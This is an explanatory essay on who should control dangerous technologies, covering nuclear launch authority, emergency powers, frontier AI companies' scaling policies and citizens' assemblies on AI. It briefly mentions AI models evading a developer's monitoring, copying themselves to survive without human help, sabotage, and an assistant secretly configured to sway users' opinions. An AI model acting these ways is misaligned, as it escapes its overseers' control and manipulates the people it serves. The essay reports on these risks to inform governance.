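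In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Protest was only part of the reason, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also frightened their leaders. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. Open-air testing also did harm in the nine years between the Pacific test and the treaty, continuing by default for most of that time.

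The nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s had more supporters but a less direct result. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, and that year voters in nine states approved freeze proposals. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected it and President Ronald Reagan continued to build new missiles. Reagan later softened his language and in 1987 signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. Some historians credit the movement with helping to bring this about, while others give more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader.

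Both movements pushed for restraint, and most Americans still favor it on nuclear testing. In August 2024, 75% of Americans, including 72% of Republicans, wanted to keep the US moratorium on nuclear tests, according to Voice of the People.

### Guardians, citizens and a second signature

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had given up control of decisions about nuclear weapons. He compared nuclear strategists to the guardians in Plato's ideal state, who rule because they know best. Dahl objected that these decisions require moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that an expert on missiles has no special insight into how many civilians it is right to threaten. Even the technical knowledge is uncertain, since nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

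Dahl did not want a vote during an attack. A democratic people can delegate a decision without losing control of it, if it sets the terms and can take the power back. He proposed panels of citizens chosen by lot, who would study an issue at length with experts' help. Their conclusions would indicate what the wider public might think if it had the same chance to learn. The panels would suit questions such as whether to keep silo missiles, but they would face the same secrecy problems as the bird-flu board, and a president could ignore their advice.

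Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor of literature, thinks reform is insufficient and nuclear weapons must be eliminated. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), she argues that they are incompatible with democracy because they let a handful of people kill millions without anyone's consent. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Scarry interprets its right to bear arms as spreading military power across the population. Her account of who holds the power is accurate, but her remedy depends on other countries. If the United States disarmed alone, its citizens would regain control over their own government's weapons but remain exposed to those of other countries.

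More modest proposals would leave retaliation to the president but add a check on first use. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University suggested in 2018 that the defence secretary should certify that an order to strike first was valid, and the attorney general that it was legal. If each of three people had a 16% chance of wrongly approving a harmful strike, as in the earlier model of the unilateralist's curse, and their errors were independent, requiring all three to agree would cut the chance of a mistaken launch to about 0.4%. The real improvement would be much smaller, because both officials owe their jobs to the president and would certify only that the order was valid and legal, not that it was wise.

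In September 2016 and again in 2017, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. It has never become law. A Congressional Research Service memo examines whether Congress may limit the president in this way. The bill would do little about false alarms like the one in 1979, because its definition of a first strike excludes any launch after the president determines that an enemy has already attacked.

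The case for a single decider rests on deterrence. An enemy is less likely to attack if it is sure that someone can retaliate at once, and a committee might disagree or be impossible to reach. This argument is persuasive for retaliation but weaker for first use, when there may be time to consult. However, American allies also rely on the threat that the United States might use nuclear weapons to stop an overwhelming conventional invasion. Requiring a vote would make that threat less believable, but it would also make a reckless first strike less likely. Nobody can measure which effect is larger, because there is no record of the wars that deterrence prevented.

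### Would the public be a brake?

Many arguments for wider control assume that ordinary people are more reluctant than leaders to use nuclear weapons. Americans' views of the 1945 bombings seem to support this. The share who say their country should not have used any atomic bombs on Japan rose from 4.3% in 1945 to 14.4% in 2015 and 36.7% in 2024, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

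Scott Sagan of Stanford and Benjamin Valentino of Dartmouth suspected that such polls made restraint look too easy. For *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), they gave a representative sample of Americans a choice like the one Truman believed he faced. In the scenario, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American troops. The president can continue a ground invasion that will kill about 20,000 more, or attack an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. Different groups read about different attacks.

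| Attack on the city | Share who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|
| Conventional bombing, 100,000 civilian deaths | 67% |
| Nuclear strike, 100,000 civilian deaths | 56% |
| Nuclear strike, 2 million civilian deaths | 48% |

About 60% of respondents said they would approve if the president ordered either nuclear strike, including some who would not have chosen that strike themselves. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino restate their conclusion that most Americans do not treat first use of nuclear weapons as taboo when it would save American soldiers.

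Another group could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader in a spiritual role without political power. *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (Preble, 2017) reports that 41.1% chose the deal and 40.3% chose the nuclear strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians. Support for the strike fell when people had a peaceful option, but Preble takes the remaining support as a sign of a desire for revenge.

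Later surveys found less support. Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) gave the same story to 444 Americans for *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, and 34.2% approved of the strike. Approval was almost the same whether the strike killed 100,000 people (34.5%) or 2 million (33.9%). The participants came from a paid online panel and averaged 35 years old, so the lower figure does not prove that Americans had changed their minds since 2015.

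*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger 2024 test of 2,957 people. Support for the strike that would kill 100,000 rose from 13.8% when the story included no estimate of American deaths to 50% when the estimate was 40,000. When the only options were the ground war and a strike killing 2 million, 27.6% chose the strike. With a strike killing 100,000 as a third option, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. Some people said the smaller strike seemed like a bargain. An adviser could influence a president in the same way, so these results raise as much concern about secret briefings as about public opinion.

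An article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva disputes this gloomy reading, arguing that support for using nuclear weapons would be much lower in reality than in a controlled experiment. It cites a related study about North Korea in which 77% of Americans opposed killing civilians with any kind of weapon. The experiment's Iran scenario also makes using the bomb look unusually attractive, because Iran has attacked first and cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

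Still, the public does not reliably restrain the use of nuclear weapons. In surveys of this kind, American military officers and strategists are significantly more reluctant than the general public to use them, which gives some support to rule by guardians. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) describes an experiment in which British parliamentarians and British and American government employees became more willing to endorse first use against a country without nuclear weapons when they learned that the public supported it.

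Information seems to push people towards restraint. Members of the public who know or care more about nuclear weapons answer more like the officers do. War Prevention Initiative summarises experiments in which vivid descriptions of a strike's effects reduced support for it. In 2025 Sagan and Valentino tested arguments for and against nuclear use, and most lost their effect when people also heard the counter-arguments. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that one argument kept its effect, the warning that an American strike would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons later. People in the 2024 survey explained their choices in writing. Of the 553 who mainly cited this danger, 545 chose the ground war, though some may have opposed the bomb first and found the reason afterwards.

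These results support Dahl's panels over a quick poll. But reading a few paragraphs online is very different from questioning experts for weeks, and an enemy attack that had just killed thousands of Americans might change a panel's mood too.

### Human control of military AI

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited the White House in September 2026, he and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). By China's account, Xi also proposed working together to prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026).

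The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is vague. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations. Neither government has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

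A human can be involved without having much control. The officers on duty in 1979 could reject what their screens showed because they could check the satellites and radars separately. If one AI system combined all the sensor data and recommended a response, a president might receive a single confident summary and have no time to check the data behind it. A president who had only seven minutes to decide and approved the recommendation would still satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.

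## Deciding in advance what officials may do in an emergency

Robert Dahl's idea that citizens can delegate a decision on terms they set applies to any emergency. Advance authorisation puts it into practice through rules, agreed beforehand, on who may do what when a stated event occurs. The public deliberates while there is time, officials act quickly when the event happens, and somebody checks afterwards whether the officials followed the rules.

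### From trigger to review

A plan that sets out in advance what officials may do in an emergency needs a trigger, someone to confirm that the trigger has been met, a list of permitted actions, a time limit, a procedure for renewal, and a review.

It is hard to define which events should trigger an emergency response. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that rules which wait for confirmed harm react too late, because a company that discovers its model was stolen is unlikely to see what the thieves do with it. Apollo Research (2025) adds that a definition that is too broad creates needless work, while one that is too complicated gives attackers time as staff debate whether it applies. Its proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would require developers to explain in a document, before releasing a model,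 why it does not endanger national security. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to the government within 24 hours.

Whoever confirms the trigger should not gain power from doing so. The Roman Republic followed this principle when it appointed a temporary dictator in a crisis, as the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman explains in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). One of the two consuls usually chose the dictator, and he could not choose himself. The dictator depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. His term lasted six months at most, and none of the about ninety dictators appointed over three centuries exceeded that limit.

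After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Ackerman wanted a modern system that would let a government act at once but make its emergency powers steadily harder to keep.

| Stage of the emergency | Support needed in the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | None; the executive acts alone |
| Next two or three months | A simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
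| Next two months | 70% |
| Each further two months | 80% |

After six or seven months, 21 members of a 100-seat legislature could end the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version that requires a 60% vote for later renewals. Ackerman doubted that this was enough, because the governing party then held 266 of the 400 seats and could reach 60% alone.

Ackerman would begin the review during the emergency by giving opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to every document, so that the government could not win votes by hiding its mistakes. After the emergency, another committee led by the opposition would have a year to publish a report on how officials had used their powers.

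The rising majorities suit powers over people, such as monitoring users, better than the power to halt a dangerous AI model. Ackerman designed them for measures that do more harm the longer they last, such as detention without trial. If officials halted a model and engineers had not fixed the fault after seven months, the same rule would let just over a fifth of legislators put the model back into use. Legislators could instead renew the halt by an ordinary majority, and the developer could end it sooner by proving that the fault was gone.

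### Thinking early, deferring or breaking the law

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), Elaine Scarry, a critic of nuclear weapons, argues that people can deliberate before an emergency and turn their conclusions into habit. She is responding to governments, which often take decisions away from citizens by claiming that an emergency leaves no time to think. Someone who has learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) doesn't stop to debate what to do when a stranger collapses, because medical experts have already debated it. Scarry's other examples include agreements between Canadian towns to help each other in disasters, and Switzerland's network of shelters.

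CPR works partly because cardiac arrests are much alike and doctors have learned from many of them. Nobody has comparable experience of serious AI incidents, so the first plans for them will probably contain mistakes. This makes it more important to rehearse and review the plans, but it doesn't justify leaving everything to improvisation.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend improvisation by the executive in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that judges and legislators should mostly defer to the executive in an emergency, because it has the best information and can act quickly and in secret. In their view, second-guessing would slow the response without making it more accurate. They also doubt that frightened leaders make systematically worse decisions, or that emergency powers usually become permanent.

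Their argument is weaker for frontier AI because the developer, not the government, starts with the best information and has a financial interest in the answer. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found a correlation between stronger emergency powers and deadlier natural disasters, which is weak evidence against deference.

Vermeule (2011) criticised Ackerman's plan in *Self-Defeating Proposals*. One weakness is that Ackerman suggested putting much of the system into an ordinary law, because he did not expect Americans to amend their constitution. A simple majority in Congress, with the president's signature, could then repeal the requirement for an 80% majority. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 is a discouraging precedent. It requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, yet presidents renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

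Oren Gross, another law professor, proposed a different approach in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). Officials who believe that only an illegal act can prevent a disaster would be allowed to commit it, but they would have to admit publicly what they did. The public would then decide, through courts, legislators or elections, whether to approve the act or punish the officials. President Abraham Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court in 1861, and Congress authorised suspension two years later. Gross hopes the model will keep emergency measures from becoming precedents that stretch the ordinary law.

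Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up fear so that they can continue it. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, were wary of any talk of leaving the constitution behind in an emergency, and they criticised Ackerman's own plan too. Gross's model is most useful for an AI emergency that no rule covers, when an official might order a data centre to shut down and then ask the legislature for approval. It offers little protection against an official who wrongly lets a dangerous AI model keep running, because punishment afterwards cannot reverse a catastrophe.

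### What to ask of a citizens' assembly

None of these theories explains how ordinary people would help write the rules. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) considers four tasks that governments might give to an assembly. Its author, Xiyue Zhang, was a 2026 Non-Trivial Research Fellow who had taken part in participatory budgeting at a school with a tradition of Quaker consensus.

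| Task | Should an assembly do it? | Xiyue's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Say what society values and how much risk it will bear | Yes | This is a moral judgement, and slow discussion improves it |
| Diagnose a technical incident | No | It needs speed, specialised knowledge and information that may be dangerous to share |
| Choose the emergency response | Only by setting limits in advance | Officials must act fast, but within limits the public has accepted |
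| Review whether institutions acted legitimately | Yes | Citizens can compare what officials did with the agreed rules |

The essay had no comments on the forum in August 2026, so its division of labour had not been criticised there. That division is convincing for diagnosis, because the experts who examine a faulty model need its logs within hours and an assembly takes weeks to recruit. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* raises the concern that a global assembly would be too slow even for setting general policy, and proposes starting with an online consultation.

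The essay is less clear about what would make officials respect the limits. Xiyue cites France's Citizens' Convention for Climate as proof that assemblies can turn values into policy, but the government weakened or dropped many of the convention's proposals. An assembly's limits would bind officials only if a legislature made them law. The assembly that reviews an emergency should also have new members, because the people who wrote the rules might be reluctant to admit the rules were at fault.

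### If-then commitments

AI companies already use a form of advance authorisation. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic (2026) describes its first policy in these terms. The policy called each group of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). The third, ASL-3, was meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons.

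The promise had some effect. Anthropic developed better filters to meet the ASL-3 standard and turned on the safeguards in May 2025. It has also applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

These commitments lack several parts of Ackerman's design. The company that confirms the trigger also sells the model, and it can change the rule without anyone else's vote. Reviews are slow compared with how fast the technology changes. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic asks outside reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving a risk report, and the report can describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before it was published.

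### Ambiguous results and false alarms

A commitment that begins with "if the model can" depends on someone being able to find out whether it can. Anthropic admits that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

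Outside testers have the same trouble. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not find the limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged, from other evidence, that the model probably couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below the threshold for designing new biological weapons, but "with some uncertainty".

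A rule set in advance can deal with uncertainty by specifying what testers must prove. An ambiguous result lets a model's release go ahead if safeguards apply only when testers prove that the model is dangerous, but stops it if safeguards apply unless testers can show that the model is safe.

The second rule will cause more false alarms. Suppose testers examine 50 models a year, one of which is dangerous. Their test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 5% of the time. They can expect about 0.9 correct alarms and 2.5 false ones a year, so almost three-quarters of the alarms will be false. If a model must also be flagged by a second, independent test with the same accuracy, about 87% of the alarms will be correct, but the chance of missing the dangerous model rises from 10% to 19%.

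The best way to use the two tests depends on what a positive result triggers. One positive result could be enough for a short pause, since a mistaken one does little damage, but a longer halt could require confirmation, like the independent checks that ended the false alarm of 1979.

### Events nobody foresaw

A list of triggers covers only the dangers that the people who wrote it thought of. According to GovAI, Anthropic removed references to cyber operations when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI suggests that the company may have thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. By September, its newest model had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released. The company restricted the version with fewer safeguards to vetted users, but no capability threshold in its policy had required this.

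One remedy is a broad trigger, such as Apollo's definition, which would cover an unforeseen event as long as it undermined something the developer had claimed about the model. However, a broad trigger also gives officials more room to declare an emergency when it suits them. A legislature could allow for this by granting only weaker powers, such as ordering a pause of a day or two, for unlisted events and requiring a vote for anything more. A trigger can also be too narrow, as Britain found in 2020 with the Civil Contingencies Act's test of urgency.

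### Rules rewritten as the threshold nears

A company that writes its own trigger can move it when a model gets close to it. Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, so outsiders can check whether it has moved a trigger in this way.

| Version | What changed | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would prompt more tests, no longer automatic safeguards. The interval between full tests rose from three months to six | The original level of ability did not need stronger safeguards, and frequent deadlines left less time for thorough testing |
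| 2.1, March 2025 | The threshold for AI research became two: automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically speeding up AI progress | To clarify which abilities needed more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The implied promise to pause disappeared, stronger security became a recommendation to the whole industry, and one higher threshold replaced the two for AI research | Acting alone could leave less careful developers in the lead |
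| 3.1, April 2026 | "Double the rate of progress" now clearly meant progress in AI, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request outside reviews and had to approve the reviewers | To formalise the trust's oversight |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons got a new definition | To match the danger more closely |
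| 3.4, July 2026 | The research threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed steady or slowed | The threshold was meant to detect AI progress that feeds on itself |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described itself as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. GovAI points out that a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the promises had looked more binding than they were. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions.

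Anthropic twice changed a rule suspiciously close to when the old version would have applied. It excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect. On 10 February 2026, it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could automate an entry-level researcher's work (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a higher one. Crossing the old threshold would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own.

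One innocent explanation is that Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its stronger models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. GovAI also argues that the burdensome consequences of reaching a threshold gave the company a reason to deny that it had done so, so a less demanding policy might produce more honest announcements.

Later events partly support this. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the new research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, and METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that this model could fully automate AI research. By declaring the threshold met before a model had clearly crossed it, Anthropic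 avoided one of the main dangers of an ambiguous test. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as its current policy on 2 December, so it had not moved the threshold again.

But crossing the threshold now has milder consequences. The policy calls for ambitious security research, complete records of important AI development work and an outside review. It requires a delay only in certain situations, for example if Anthropic has a clear lead over its rivals and can't make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a delay of at least six weeks before training the next model (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), and said that no incident had prompted it. The delay was voluntary, and outsiders could not have required it.

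Other companies have revised their rules too. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI said so publicly and the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic danger and left it to its ordinary usage rules. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September.

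A rule could let a company tighten a threshold immediately but require it to wait, say, 90 days and take public comment before loosening one. If a model crossed the old threshold during the wait, the old safeguards would apply. This would be better than a complete ban on revisions, which would preserve bad thresholds along with good ones. A legislature would have to impose the waiting period, because a company could drop one it had set for itself.

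### A 72-hour rule, worked through

Suppose Parliament passes such a law for AI developers in Britain, after a citizens' assembly has recommended limits on what officials may do. The law is triggered when the director of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, confirms that a model has produced a working attack on widely used software and that the developer's monitoring failed to detect it. The schedule below is invented, but its division of responsibilities comes from *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026).

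| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of discovering the attack | Developer | Saves the logs, suspends outside access to the model and notifies the institute, which starts the 72-hour clock |
| By hour 24 | Director of the institute | Confirms the trigger, or ends the suspension if tests show a false alarm |
| Hours 24 to 48 | Technology secretary | Chooses from a fixed list: keep the suspension, warn other developers, or give details of the attack to the people who maintain the software |
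| By hour 72 | Technology secretary | Tells the public what has stopped, why, who is investigating and when to expect more news |
| Hour 72 | Parliamentary committee with an opposition chair | Lets the suspension end, or extends it for up to 14 days; any further extension needs a vote in the House of Commons |
| Within 30 days of the end | Independent reviewer | Publishes who knew what, who decided what and why, but withholds details of the attack until the software is fixed |

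A new assembly would then use the reviewer's report to judge whether officials had stayed within the limits. It could also recommend changes to the trigger before the next incident.

Mistakes under this rule would have fairly minor consequences. Needless suspensions would total fewer than three days a year across all 50 models, given the error rates in the earlier example and a second test by the institute that ended most false alarms after a day. Wrongly ending a suspension would be more serious, and would happen in one in ten real cases.

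The European Union's code of practice gives developers between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). A government that first heard of the attack after 15 days could not use a 72-hour power to contain it. Even a quick suspension can't recall an attack that the model has already given to a user, so the software's maintainers may need the details before anyone has finished the diagnosis.

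The institute could meet its 24-hour deadline only if it had prepared. Xiyue calls for secure channels, standards for preserving evidence and a clear division of authority to be in place before an incident. The institute would also need staff on call and an existing agreement giving it access to the model's logs, or it would spend the first day negotiating that access with the developer's lawyers.

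## Attempts to give the public a say over frontier AI

The citizens' assembly in the 72-hour example is hypothetical. No real assembly has yet set limits on dangerous AI capabilities, but since 2023 companies, universities and governments have tried several other ways of asking people about AI.

| Exercise | Who took part | How long it took | What the organisers asked | Power over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
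| Risk ranking for OpenAI | 1,000 Americans who matched the population by age, gender, income and region | Two weeks in June 2023 | What would make AI safe for the public | OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond |
| Stanford forum on AI agents | 503 people in the United States and India | Held in November 2025 | How companies should develop and deploy AI agents | Advice to six companies |
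| Snohomish County assembly, Washington state | 40 residents drawn by lot | Three weekends | How the county government should use AI | Recommendations to the county |
| EU code of practice | More than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others with an interest | About nine months, ending in July 2025 | How AI developers should meet their legal duties | Comments on drafts that 13 experts wrote |

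### What companies and a county did with the answers

The Collective Intelligence Project, the organisation behind the trilemma, ran the exercise for OpenAI and published the results in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Participants chose between pairs of statements about making AI safe and could add their own. Staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements, but the five most popular all came from participants. The most popular was a worry that people would rely too heavily on AI systems they don't understand, and the least popular was a call to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild".

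Dangerous capabilities came up only within broader categories. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 types of concern, and oversight, understanding and governance scored highest. Misuse, which included help with making weapons, was the highest-ranked specific risk. "Advanced AI", which included AI agents taking over, came sixth overall.

OpenAI could not have derived a threshold from this ranking. One of the most popular statements was that AI should "help (not hurt) people", which hardly anyone would dispute and no evaluator could test. The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. That suited their purpose of choosing harms for researchers to measure, but anyone consulting the public about a threshold would have to keep such a statement, because a complete ban is a possible answer.

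OpenAI sent the questions to some ChatGPT users and met six of the participants. In its published response, it agreed that over-reliance needed more thorough testing, but it mostly described work already under way and did not name any decision it would change.

In 2023, Anthropic trained an experimental model on principles from roughly 1,000 Americans. According to Noema, its answers were less biased in some areas than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. But the company had no obligation to consult the public again, and a small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

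Participants in *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, had more chance to learn. They read briefing materials vetted by outside organisations, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts. They favoured using AI agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial uses, but open to them with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action. A capability threshold similarly requires better protection before a riskier step. This suggests that ordinary people can think about risk in terms of such conditions, although nobody asked them about weapons or about models that could automate AI research.

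It is unclear whether any of the six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) changed a product as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the participants' views underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the six.

Members of the Snohomish County assembly spent about 25 hours each on it, more than 1,000 hours in total. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they discussed bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. A county can decide how its staff use chatbots, but not which models a developer trains or releases.

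### The drafting of the European code

Only the European exercise dealt directly with the most dangerous capabilities. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), contributors to the code included model developers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) reports that thirteen independent experts organised the work in four groups. The contributors were not chosen by lot, so they represented people with an interest in the result more than the European public.

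The first draft of the code, in November 2024, named six risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, every developer had to assess only four, and automated research and discrimination had moved to a list of other risks to consider. Civil society groups objected to the weaker treatment of discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, but the final code kept the same four.

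The code requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, but the drafters did not specify where the tiers should lie. The more than 1,000 contributors therefore influenced which dangers developers must examine and how developers must describe their risk limits, but not how much risk is tolerable.

The experts missed their deadline. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *AI Act deadline missed as EU GPAI Code delayed until August* that the code was due by 2 May 2025, and that a later date would leave companies little or no time before their legal duties under the AI Act began on 2 August. The Commission published it on 10 July, just over three weeks before then. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from consulting so many people, because technology companies and the American government were also lobbying against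 the drafts. The delay did not postpone the legal duties, so it probably mainly harmed companies, which had less time to prepare.

The code is voluntary, but Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* points out that developers who reject it must prove in some other way that they comply with the law. Meta refused to sign. CCIA, an industry group, complained that the final version still placed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers", which suggests that the code had some effect. Of the exercises in this section, this one had the most power over frontier AI and gave ordinary citizens the smallest part.

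### How AI can shorten a consultation

A citizens' assembly takes months partly because people need time to read each other's views and agree on wording. AI and simpler statistical tools can speed up both tasks.

Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan's government has used to inform policy, collects short statements and asks people whether they agree with each one. It then groups people who voted alike and looks for statements that have support in every group. One way to score a statement is to multiply together the shares of each group that agree with it. If everyone in a group of 900 agrees with a statement but nobody in a group of 100 does, the statement scores zero, even though 90% of people support it.

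| | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 90% agree | 10% agree | 82% agree | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Statement B | 70% agree | 70% agree | 70% agree | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

Statement A would win an ordinary vote, but Statement B does much better on this measure because the small group supports it too. Organisers can find statements like B among thousands of replies within minutes.

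A language model can also draft a common position. Google DeepMind researchers tested this with more than 5,000 people in Britain (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, *Science*, 2024). Members of small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. An AI system drafted several group statements and predicted which the members would rank highest. The members then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and their views moved somewhat closer together. However, the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. The system also did not check whether anyone's claims were true, so the experiment is better evidence that AI can help people agree than that it helps them reach the right answer.

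Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, sees promise in these tools but warns that automatic summaries tend to lose unusual opinions and make people sound more united than they are. If 200 of 10,000 replies raise a problem in one neighbourhood, a summary may put them in a vague category or leave them out. This would matter especially for capability thresholds, because a large group is most useful when a few members notice a danger that specialists have missed. Organisers can reduce the risk by letting participants see how the tool classified their replies and correct mistakes.

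The models that write the summaries have their own biases. An investigation by The Economist, described in Noema, compared 25 frontier models with a survey of people in 88 countries. The models often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent, and some were more secular or individualist than any society. Barry and Gubbels criticise replacing citizens with AI simulations in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A simulation can only reproduce what its makers already know about people, and nobody has authorised it to speak for those people.

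An AI assistant can also change what people think. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that had been secretly configured to favour one side. They were more likely to argue for that side and to agree with it in a later survey. An AI company that provided the assistant for a consultation on its own limits could influence the result without tampering with the votes.

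Claims about the size of AI-assisted consultations need checking. Weinberg writes that AI tools processed replies from more than 100,000 people before Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and that the results contributed to the summit's declaration. That account is hard to reconcile with the government's programme of events before the summit, which consisted mainly of workshops with expert bodies and question-and-answer sessions on social media. Better-supported examples are smaller or less thorough. In 2022, almost 6,500 people from 32 countries joined online discussions in Meta's forum on harassment in virtual reality. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week in 2025, but they took part as customers and did not deliberate with each other.

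Collecting opinions can now be quick. It takes longer to recruit people who don't already use the product, give them evidence they can trust, and get someone in power to promise to act on what the participants decide.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In 2026 the argument moved from how AI should behave to how fast companies should develop it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, but two developments changed his mind.

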